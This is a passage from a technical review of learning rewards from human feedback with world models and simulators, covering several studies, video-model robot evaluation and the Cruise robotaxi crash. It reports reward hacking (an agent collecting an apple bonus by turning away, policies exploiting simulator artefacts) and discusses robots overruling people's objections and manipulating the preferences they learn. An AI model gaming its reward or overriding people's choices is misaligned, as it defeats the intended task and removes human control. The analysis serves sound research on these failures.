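A bad belief model can make things worse, though. If the person knows the chance of a fall is 30% but the algorithm models them as believing it is 60%, the algorithm understates the harm of a fall by about half, and the robot will cross some ledges it should avoid.

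Designers can partly check a belief model by testing whether it predicts what people do. Hong and colleagues found in simulations that the gap between predicted and actual choices tracked the reward error better than the size of the error about the dynamics did. But this check can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices, such as the three in the ledge table.

The case for modelling beliefs is therefore strongest when there is separate evidence about them. This evidence can come from tasks with known goals or from direct questions, like the one Gong and Zhang asked about spilled coffee. Without it, joint inference relies heavily on its starting assumptions. In Gong and Zhang's simulation, for instance, the artificial rater had the kind of reward and beliefs that the algorithm was designed to find. Fitting a bootstrapped return avoids the need to identify beliefs, but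 it doesn't work when people judge the quality of decisions.

### Overruling people

A system that models people's mistakes can use the model as a reason to ignore their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot designed to satisfy people's inferred preferences as well as possible would take control away from an irrational person, because its own choices would satisfy those preferences better. The Lunar Lander assistant did something similar on a small scale, and the players liked the result. But they were playing a game with an agreed goal, and the system only changed how they pursued it.

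The risk is greater when the system might be wrong about the world. Suppose a robot assigns a 90% probability to a ledge being safe and a 10% probability to it causing a fall 30% of the time. The expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−25.8) = 2.8, so the robot prefers the ledge to the road. If a person then objects and the robot attributes the objection to a false belief, it crosses anyway.

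The objection may also be evidence about the ledge, since even people who are often too cautious can know something that the robot does not. If people object to 90% of dangerous ledges and 30% of safe ones, the chance that this ledge is dangerous rises from 10% to 25%. Crossing is then worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−25.8) = −1.95, and the robot should take the road.

Gong and Zhang suggest two gentler responses to a suspected false belief. The robot can tell the person about it, or it can act as the person expects whenever feasible. Telling the person gives them a chance to correct either their own belief or the robot's, but it also lets the robot influence the preferences it is supposed to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They propose detecting such manipulation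 by checking whether it leads people to act against their own reward function. However, the system must already know a person's reward function to apply that test. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that their definition does not yet capture a person's mental integrity or right to decide for themselves.

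## Preferences given on simulated rollouts

Simulated rollouts let people watch a robot cross a ledge or fall from it without putting a real robot at risk. An algorithm may need clips of falls to learn how bad a fall is, and a simulator can supply them when people are reluctant to film real ones.

The drawback is that the person now judges a world model's predictions. Even someone who understands the real world perfectly and answers carefully may be judging events that could not happen.

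### Rating dangers without performing them

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) presented ReQueST, a method that learns a reward from a user's labels on imagined behaviour, starting with a small set of labelled demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Train a world model on recordings of how the environment responds to actions.
2. Search the world model for rollouts that would be informative to ask about.
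3. Ask the user to label each step of these rollouts as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train a group of reward models on the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the user is satisfied.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the learned reward and the world model.

The search looks for four kinds of rollout: those on which the reward models disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything the user has labelled. The high-reward rollouts help to catch reward hacking, where behaviour scores well although the user doesn't want it. For each kind, the search maximises

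J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful a label for rollout τ would be, p(τ) is the probability of the rollout under the world model, and λ sets how much realism matters.

The best value of λ depended on the task. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and was tested in the opposite corner, next to a trap. Agents that learned from real rollouts had rarely seen the trap, and they failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent never entered it. Here λ was zero, so the rollouts could jump the agent to places it could not have reached in one step. This did no harm because the simulated user labelled only the place where the agent ended up. A user who compared whole rollouts might have rewarded the jump itself.

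In a car racing game, by contrast, unconstrained searches produced rollouts that made no sense to a viewer, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each rollout from a real image and keep the later images close to the world model's predictions.

These experiments don't show how people cope with simulation errors. The users were programs that knew the true reward, and the navigation task used hand-written dynamics. ReQueST also had no advantage in the navigation task when the agent was tested from the corner where it had trained.

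### Human raters and flickering apples

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through its own camera and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Raters spent another 10 hours watching short simulated clips and drawing a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

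The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training, and all of them were contractors' mistakes during exploration. Removing the recordings of those mistakes did not significantly change the final agent's safety. One likely reason is that raters had instructions to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so they could penalise the approach without seeing a fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers give no such warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor becomes unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

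Errors in the world model harmed both the ratings and the planning. Apples flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. Raters were told to give a score of zero if they couldn't tell what was happening, to treat a distorted apple as absent if they were unsure, and to treat an apple as new if it vanished as the agent approached and came back as it retreated. Such rules make ratings more consistent, but the ratings describe the apples in the simulation, which may not match those in the arena.

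Another weakness of the reward was that raters scored how close the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a 100-point bonus whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply, as it does when the agent eats an apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away. In principle, it would also collect the bonus if a nearby apple vanished from the simulation without being eaten.

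Ideally, designers would also use the world model to check the finished agent before deployment. Rahtz and colleagues' models were not accurate enough for this, so they chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena itself. Such testing isn't an option where failures are dangerous. More data would have helped but not removed every error, since a world model trained on 100,000 recordings still made some of the same ones.

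### Comparing simulated clips

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) asked users only which of two simulated rollouts they preferred, which is less tedious than scoring every moment of a clip. They reused rollouts from their planner, which tried many action sequences in the world model, kept the best, generated variations on them and repeated the process. They saved rollouts from every round so that users would see both clumsy and skilful behaviour, then chose the pairs whose answers would be most informative. Their method needed significantly fewer interactions with the environment than methods without a world model.

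The later rounds show the user what the planner currently rates most highly, so the user can quickly notice if the learned reward leads to unwanted behaviour. The user may also see the planner exploiting an error in the world model. But the user's answers train only the reward model, so they can't correct that error.

In DROPJ, a more recent method, a person generates the rollouts. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 600 recorded drives in a car racing game. A person then drove inside the world model for ten half-minute episodes, deliberately making some mistakes. The driving took five minutes, while ReQueST needed about four hours of computing to produce 75 short rollouts for the same game.

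Next, the person compared pairs of clips from these drives. They first said whether each clip was safe, and chose between the two only if both were. If just one clip was safe, the algorithm gave it a target preference probability of 1. If both were safe, the preferred clip's target was 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, while a target of 1 pushes the gap as wide as the reward model allows. Safety therefore tends to outweigh speed. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem, but their proof establishes only that safety labels have more influence during training, not that the final agent will be safe.

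With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car slowed down for bends and almost never left the road. It spent less time on the grass than a car trained in a similar way without the safety questions (p = 0.02), but its driving score was also lower (p = 0.006). These figures come from ten test drives per method, and one person gave most of the feedback.

The labellers could skip a pair if the simulation was too distorted or the choice was unclear. A second person labelled 600 of the same pairs as the first. Both skipped 172 of them, and in another 38 cases only one did, partly because they disagreed about which distortions mattered. When both answered and at least one clip was unsafe, they disagreed only about 2% of the time. This agreement matters because the method is sensitive to wrong answers. In a separate test with deliberately corrupted answers, the car's safety held up fairly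 well with up to 10% of them wrong but broke down above 15%.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also repeated the procedure with much worse world models. With only 25 recorded drives, the model could barely reproduce bends, but the car still drove surprisingly well. With 10, the car could hardly drive. They attribute this failure to planning, which is plausible, but the same poor model also produced the clips that people judged, so it may have affected their feedback too. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to combine feedback on clips from a good model with planning in a bad one, and the reverse.

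### How a label can reward an error

A simulated clip that clearly shows an impossible event can be worse than a blurry one. In the maze example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, one simulated run reaches the exit in seven steps and the other takes three by passing through a wall. Suppose a run loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the exit. The short run then scores 7 points and the long one 3, so a person who adds up the points in each clip will choose the short run about 98% of the time.

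This choice isn't a mistake about the reward, since the person does want the robot to arrive sooner. The trouble comes from what else could explain it. Here are two rewards that predict the same choice:

| | Intended reward | Reward for entering the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −1 | 0 |
| Step into the wall | −1 | 4 |
| Reaching the exit | 10 | 10 |
| Total for the seven-step run | 3 | 10 |
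| Total for the three-step run | 7 | 14 |

With the intended reward, the robot will take the long way round once engineers correct the world model. With the other reward, it can keep pushing against the real wall forever, collecting 4 points for every attempt. Correcting the world model doesn't help, because the error is now in the reward. More comparisons between possible routes could help. If the person also prefers a five-step route to a seven-step one, and neither touches a wall, the algorithm has evidence that each step lowers the reward.

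The answer also depends on whether the person judges the result or the decisions that led to it. Someone judging decisions may reject the short run because walking into a wall is normally pointless, so the same person could give opposite labels at different times. How often real raters reward impossible shortcuts is unknown. The labellers in the driving study could skip distorted clips, which should reduce the problem, but only when the error is visible, and a simulated car that grips a wet bend slightly too well looks normal.

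Such errors could also mislead the viewer about the real world. If a faulty simulator never shows a robot falling off a dangerous ledge, a viewer who trusts it may stop fearing the ledge after only a dozen safe crossings, and then give misleading feedback about real robots as well.

### Rewards for images that cannot exist

Even an exactly correct reward function would not solve the problem, as Talvitie found with the shooting game, Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting its centre. The explosion after a hit shows how many points the player won.

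In one version of the experiment, the world model predicts each pixel from a small window of the previous image. When a bullet is just below a target, the window for some pixels is too small to include the bullet, so the model draws the explosion wrongly. The real game never produces that image. A reward function could give it 20 points, 0 or −1,000 and still be correct for every image that can occur in the game. Data from the real game can't show which number is right, but the choice can determine whether planning works.

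Talvitie's answer is to choose the number that makes the simulated rewards match the real ones. Imagine running the same actions in the game and in the world model. At step t the game is in state s_t, the model is in state z_t, and the action is a_t. If R is the true reward and R-hat the learned one, the error in the model's estimate of a return over N steps is at most

Σ γ^(t−1) × expected value of |R(s_t, a_t) − R-hat(z_t, a_t)|, for t = 1 to N

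Talvitie calls this sum the hallucinated reward error. For instance, with a discount factor of 0.9, if a shot earns 20 points at the fifth step but the simulated explosion earns nothing, the error is 0.9⁴ × 20, or about 13 points. If the reward function gives the faulty image 20 points, the error is zero, although the image is still wrong.

The proof relies on both returns averaging over the same action sequences. The gap between them is therefore an average of differences in reward at matching steps, which can't exceed the average size of those differences. The result requires a game without randomness and simulated actions chosen independently of the state, such as random ones. It has no separate term for errors in the dynamics, so in principle a world model that looks nothing like the game could support good planning if its rewards matched.

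Talvitie tested this in three versions of the game, with 50 runs of each method. The table gives the results for a world model that had learned to correct errors in its own rollouts.

| What the world model couldn't predict | Correct reward, written by hand | Reward learned from real images | Reward learned from simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lowest score | Higher | About as good as a perfect model |
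| The movement of the targets' centres | Lowest score | Higher | Highest |
| The shape of explosions | Failed | Poor | About as good as a perfect model |

The correct reward did worst even in the first version, because it depended on exact explosion shapes and the simulated images still contained small errors. The reward learned from real images happened to tolerate such errors better. A conventionally trained world model did well in the first version, but in the second its errors quickly compounded, and only the reward learned from simulated images did better than random play.

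These rewards came from taking the same actions in the real game. Designers can't do that for dangerous actions, which are the reason for using simulated rollouts. A human rater might instead judge what a garbled image is supposed to represent. The instructions in the apple experiment often prevented this, because raters had to treat a distorted apple as absent if they were unsure. By Talvitie's argument, an apple that is really there should earn its usual reward however distorted it looks.

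The maze is a harder case. The simulated robot passes through the wall and ends up at the exit, a position that is also possible in reality. But the same actions would leave a real robot behind the wall. The exit should therefore earn 10 points when the robot gets there by an open route and nothing when it goes through the wall, but a reward that depends only on the current state can't differ between the two routes. It would need a penalty for entering the wall that cancels the 10 points. Correcting the world model is a more direct way to fix errors like this.

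### Asking which rollout is realistic

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose using people's comparisons for this correction. They ask people which rollout is more physically realistic, rather than which is better, and train the world model on the answers. In the maze, someone who prefers the short run for its speed can still say that the long one is more realistic.

The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward of a clip with its log-likelihood, which measures how probable the world model considers it:

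ℓ(clip) = Σ log T-hat(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

P(A judged more realistic than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

Training minimises the sum of −log P over the answers people gave. For single steps from the same state, P is the model's probability for the chosen outcome divided by the sum of its probabilities for both outcomes. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that a robot pushing against a wall passes through it and a 30% chance that it stays put. If a person says that staying put is more realistic, P is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 and the loss is 1.1. If training changes the two probabilities to 5% and 90%, P rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

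A binary answer contains much less information than an observed transition. In four small puzzle games, a model trained from scratch on a million comparisons was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, one trained on a thousand observed transitions. Plain preferences took seven seconds per comparison in the driving study, and at that rate a million answers would take more than 1,900 hours.

RENEW makes better use of the labels. It starts with a world model that has already learned from observed transitions, and asks mainly about situations where several versions of the model disagree. In mazes, 1,600 labels had the following effect on the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly:

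| Maze size | Before | Labels spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 evenly spread labels made the original model slightly worse, while the same number chosen by RENEW improved it. But in two tasks with continuous motion, evenly spread labels worked better in one of the two set-ups tested.

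All of these labels came from a program rather than from people. The program knew the true next state and picked whichever prediction was closer to it, and each clip was only one step long. Such a program could have supplied the true transition instead, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that their method is then a weaker form of ordinary training. The method would be more useful with human labelers, who can often spot an impossible event without being able to specify exactly what should have happened. But they may find it hard to choose between two predictions that are both wrong. The experiments measured only the accuracy and uncertainty of the world model, so they don't establish that an agent planning in the repaired model would behave better. A single remaining error may be enough for the agent to exploit.

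Realism labels also introduce people's beliefs into the world model. Someone who wrongly thinks that a tile is slippery will label a slip realistic, which puts the false belief in the world model instead of the reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues limit their proposal to obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls, where such beliefs are less of a concern.

The formula implies a more serious problem with rare accidents. Suppose a person knows that a ledge causes a fall 30% of the time. If asked whether a fall or a safe crossing is more realistic, they may always choose the safe crossing because it is more likely. Training then pushes the predicted chance of a fall towards zero. The model would learn the correct 30% only if people chose the fall in 30% of their answers. A designer could avoid this by asking whether each event is possible and estimating the probabilities from other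 data.

### Credit assigned by the world model

A world model can also affect the reward when every clip is real, because some methods use it for credit assignment within a clip.

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses a transformer as its world model. When the transformer makes a prediction, it gives each earlier state an attention weight, which is roughly how much it draws on that state. The method treats these weights as a measure of importance and encourages the reward model to divide a clip's predicted total reward in proportion to them. For example, if the predicted total is 8 and the clip's four states have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, their target rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 5.6 and 0.8.

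An earlier paper on a similar idea, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), adds a penalty to the training loss instead. The penalty is the KL divergence between the attention weights and the predicted rewards, normalized to sum to 1.

In simulated robot tasks, the 2024 method learned faster and produced better policies than earlier ones, and the states it singled out looked reasonable. But as the paper acknowledges, the method assumes that states important for the world model's predictions are also important to the person. That assumption can fail even if the world model is accurate. For example, the moment when a robot lets go of a cup may be very useful for predicting what comes next, even if the person cares only about whether the cup breaks.

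A wrong world model would add further errors. Suppose that most spills in the training data happened on blue tiles by chance, and the world model learned to predict spills from floor colour. Blue tiles would then get high attention weights and a large share of the reward or blame for any clip with them. The total reward for each clip could still be correct, so the reward model would predict the person's answers well. The mistake would appear only when the robot planned a route with many blue tiles or none. This is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result.

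The world model can also influence the reward less directly. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues first trained a network to predict what follows each action, then built the reward model on the network's internal representation of states and actions. In three simulated walking and running tasks, 50 labels worked as well as 500 did with existing methods. With so few labels, the reward model depends heavily on that representation. If the network represented wet and dry tiles the same way, the reward model would have difficulty learning that a person treats them differently.

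## Robots and vehicles: from simulation to the real world

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real machine because the simulator gets friction, delays, lighting or people's reactions slightly wrong. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance or safety the sim-to-real gap. They can measure it by running the same policy in the simulator and on the real machine.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 1995 paper by Jakobi and colleagues as an early account of the problem. They evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulation, then ran them on the real robot. The behaviour carried over best when the simulation contained realistic amounts of noise.

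### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation extends this idea from noise to the simulator's settings. The designer lists features that may differ in reality, such as friction, weight, motor delay or lighting, and gives each one a range. The simulator then draws new values for every training run. If ξ is one set of values and T_ξ the dynamics that result, training looks for

max over π of [ average over ξ of the expected return of π under T_ξ ]

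This helps because a policy can't rely on a quirk that changes from run to run. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop at a line, and its cameras can't detect how slippery the road is. Its braking distance is v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the road's grip and g is 9.8.

| Road | Grip (μ) | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's best estimate | 0.8 | 6.4 m |
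| Slightly worn surface | 0.7 | 7.3 m |
| Wet surface | 0.5 | 10.2 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 25.5 m |

A policy trained only on the best estimate learns to start braking 6.4 metres before the line, so on the worn surface it overshoots by 0.9 metres. If training varies the grip between 0.5 and 0.9 and penalises overshooting heavily, the policy learns to start braking about 10.2 metres before it and stops in time on the first three roads. A policy with some memory can do better by braking lightly, estimating the grip from the car's response, and adjusting.

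On packed snow, the car still slides about 15 metres past the line. Adding snow to the simulator may not fix this, because training maximises the average score across trips. Suppose 1% of the simulated roads are snowy, braking early enough for snow loses 1 point for lost time on every trip, and sliding through the line loses 80. Braking later then loses only 0.8 points per trip on average, so training favours braking later. Planning for the worst case would make the car brake early every time.

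More fundamentally, designers can randomise only what they thought to include. No value of μ adds a cyclist or a fallen tree to the simulation. Domain randomisation, like worst-case planning, also does not correct a wrong reward.

### A steering policy trained in generated video

The company comma.ai makes a driver-assistance system that steers ordinary cars under the driver's supervision. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training the system's steering policy. One policy imitated recorded human driving. Another trained in a "reprojective" simulator, which takes a real camera image, estimates distances in the scene, and redraws it from a slightly different position. The third trained in a learned world model that generates each new video frame from the previous frames and the car's movement. This world model had 500 million parameters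 and was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings.

In both simulators, another model supplied the correct action at each step. It received one second of the recorded future, so it could plan a path back to where the human driver ended up. Goff and colleagues also used domain randomisation, varying effects such as wind and delayed steering in a separate model of the car. They could change these effects without retraining the world model.

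They tested the policies in a different simulator, and also measured how well each one predicted recorded trips:

| | Imitation only | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position (24 tests) | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Completed a lane change (20 tests) | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| Error in predicting recorded trips | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that best predicted human driving drove by far the worst. It had not been trained to recover from its own small mistakes, which soon took it into situations missing from the recordings.

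The policy learned to exploit an artefact of the reprojective simulator. The further the car strayed from the recorded path, the more distorted the redrawn image became, so the policy could use the distortion instead of the road to work out how to steer. A real camera produces no such distortion. To discourage the policy from relying on it, Goff and colleagues added noise to the features that the policy extracts from each image, which limited them to about 700 bits of information. The simulator also treated the scene as fixed, so the driver of a neighbouring car never reacted if the policy swerved towards them.

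The world model also had errors. When the researchers commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated video showed a smaller shift on average over 1,500 rollouts.

Both simulator-trained policies later steered real cars for a group of 500 users over about two months. The policy from the world model covered 40,026 trips and was switched on for 52% of the distance, while the other covered 47,047 trips and was on for 48%. This is good evidence that a policy trained in a learned simulator can be useful on real roads, at least for steering, since a conventional system controlled the speed. These figures don't measure safety, because drivers may leave a system on either because it steers well or because they overestimate it.

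### Testing robots in generated video

Real-world robot tests are slow, and some are too dangerous to run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried replacing these tests with generated video. They adapted the company's Veo 2 video model to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after a given series of arm movements. The policy being tested could then choose its movements in response to the generated images.

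The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second video and marked it as a success or failure. Across all experiments, the team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

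The team also edited the starting images to include new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects to pick up, then recreated these scenes with real props. To measure ranking error, they found, for each condition, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other condition that the simulator put in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. If two conditions have real success rates of 80% and 60% and the simulator reverses them, the ranking error is 0.2. When the team used the simulator to rank the kinds of change by how much they hurt the best policy, the ranking error was only 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions to compare. The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

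Generated video also let the researchers look for dangerous behaviour without putting anybody at risk. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop when told to, even though a pair of scissors was in the way. When the team staged these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

Such tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, because the simulator may never generate the dangerous event. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate. In one of their videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

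### Right order, wrong success rate

As the parcel example showed, a model can rank policies perfectly and still get their success rates wrong. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but an engineer needs the actual failure rate to decide whether either is safe enough to use.

The Veo simulator was too pessimistic, but other video models are too optimistic. In *BridgeV2W* (2026), people also judged generated videos, and the resulting success rates tended to be too high. The video model showed successful grasps when the gripper was slightly out of place, but the same errors made the real robot fail. *BridgeV2W* attributes this to training mostly on expert demonstrations, which taught the model to correct minor mistakes. Two of the world models in *GroundedDream* were also too optimistic.

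To illustrate how this bias affects rankings, suppose the world model makes some failures look like successes, and whoever judges the video then mistakes 10% of the remaining failures for successes.

| Policy | Real success rate | Share of failures that the video shows as successes | Success rate in the video | Success rate reported by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 84% | 85.6% |
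| B | 40% | 20% | 52% | 56.8% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 72% | 74.8% |

The simulator correctly ranks policy A above policy B, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to about 29. Policy C is worse than B in reality, but most of its failures are near misses. The video model turns many of them into successes, so C scores well above B in simulation.

Training inside the world model could produce policies like C, because a policy earns the full reward when the video shows a near miss as a success. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an artefact. The accurate rankings in the Veo study are therefore weaker evidence of how well the simulator would rank policies optimised inside it.

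### People and learned judges

The studies most relevant to preference learning are those in which a person or a learned model judges the generated video. In *BridgeV2W*, more careful raters would not have fixed the problem, because "success" is the right answer about a video that shows a firm grasp, even if the real robot would drop the object. The raters were testing policies, not training a reward model, but a reward learned from their answers would give full credit to slightly misplaced grasps.

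Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied this kind of judgment on a much larger scale. They joined 324,000 generated segments into full episodes, each made of about 20 to 30 segments. Three people then independently compared each episode with what had happened on a real robot, using this scale:

| Score | Simulated outcome | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Matches reality | Realistic |
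| 2 | Matches reality | Visibly flawed |
| 1 | Does not match reality | Stable and mostly convincing |
| 0 | Does not match reality | Badly distorted |

For preference learning, the episodes that score 1 are the most worrying, because a rater who cannot see the real outcome would have little reason to skip them.

Because human scoring is slow, Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to predict the scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. An error of one level can still be serious, because confusing a 1 with a 2 reverses the judgment of whether the simulation got the outcome right.

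Judges without this training did much worse. When the researchers asked a vision-language model to rate the physics of each interaction, its ratings correlated slightly negatively with the human scores (−0.11). An automatic measure of background stability did even worse (−0.45), because a frozen video that ignores the robot's actions has a perfectly stable background.

Learned judges can also rate failures as successes. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the judge scored roughly 100 rollouts about one point higher on average than people did, on a scale from 0 to 5. It gave a 4 or 5 to some videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

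*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) tries to prevent such mistakes by telling the judge which errors to look for, such as objects that move without the gripper touching them, objects that keep drifting towards the goal after the gripper lets go, and sudden jumps to the finished state. The judge has to describe what caused the result before it gives a verdict. This seems sensible, but it can catch only errors visible in the video.

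*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) first tests the judge alone, checking whether it correctly recognises the outcome a video shows. It then tests whether the judge and world model together reproduce the success rates of five policies in a conventional simulator, from 200 starting scenes. Testing the judge alone matters because its errors and the world model's errors need different remedies. More human labels can improve the judge, but they don't correct the world model's predictions unless engineers also train it on them.

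### Training on generated successes

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside video generated by a world model. A small neural network classified each attempt as a success or failure from the images, and its output served as the reward. The paper describes a grasp that succeeds in the world model but fails on the real robot. A policy trained on many such clips would learn to fail in the same way.

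The method's main attraction is that it needs little real data. On a standard set of simulated tasks, policies trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning with 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks raised the success rate to 44.6%. Using the same number of attempts to build a world model, then training the policies inside it, raised the success rate to 69.5%.

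During training, however, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the success rate in the test environment lagged behind. Jiang and colleagues then recorded new attempts with the improved policy and used them to update the world model, after which the two rates agreed more closely. In a comparison on two groups of tasks, a world model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy led to 77.5% success. Replacing 1,000 of these with attempts by the improved policy led to 82.5%, so the source of the data mattered as well as the amount.

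They also started some rollouts just before the critical moment of a task, which gave errors less time to compound. Without this step, success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Two other projects report gains on real robots. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each generated sequence is and gives doubtful ones less influence on training. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) uses feedback from a world model to make a robot's actions better match the visual outcomes it predicts.

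| Study | Real tasks | Success before training in the world model | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 3 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 3 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| *HaWMPO* | 2 | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | 43.4% | 75.1% |

A real robot can learn a lot from an imperfect world model, but the gains depend on how well the method controls the model's errors. On the less precise Piper arm, an earlier method without the same safeguards added only three successes in 90 trials, compared with 12 for the method of Jiang and colleagues. The samples are small, at 30 trials per task. Success rates also count every failure equally, whether the robot drops a banana or hits a person.

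*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) focuses on near misses like those that made policy C look good. It collects attempts that almost succeeded and trains the world model to predict success or failure along with the video. The model should then predict false successes less often, but the policy may still produce near misses unlike those in the data.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Its operator was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into a detailed timeline. The main events were:

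| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal. The software predicts that she will leave the taxi's lane in time, and the taxi keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her. |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer. |
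| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front left wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.8 | The taxi stops. About a twentieth of a second later, it starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The rule behind the last movement was sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor collision may cause another one. The software was designed to pull over after some collisions and make an emergency stop after others. According to Cruise's summary of the Exponent analysis, the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

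Some of the sensors had recorded evidence that the pedestrian was trapped. Koopman notes that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the taxi's movement and made a front wheel spin. The software registered the wheel slip as a problem with the taxi's motion and slowed the taxi to a stop, without recognising that somebody was trapped. If it had not stopped, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

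Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite the crash in *RENEW* as a case of a system acting on incorrect dynamics. More precisely, the software first got the state wrong. Its picture of the scene did not include a person under the car, so it wrongly predicted that moving would be harmless.

Even a small chance that someone was under the taxi should have been enough to keep it still. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting in the lane loses an expected 1 point, while pulling over loses 1,000 points if somebody is under the car and nothing otherwise. Pulling over is then better only if the chance of a trapped person is below 0.1%. The software had just tracked a pedestrian, registered a collision and lost track of her, so a reasonable estimate would have been far higher. By acting on a single classification of the crash, the software in effect treated that chance as zero.

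Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed remote staff's approval before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The investigators' findings also cast doubt on Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. After hitting her, the taxi could still have avoided dragging her.

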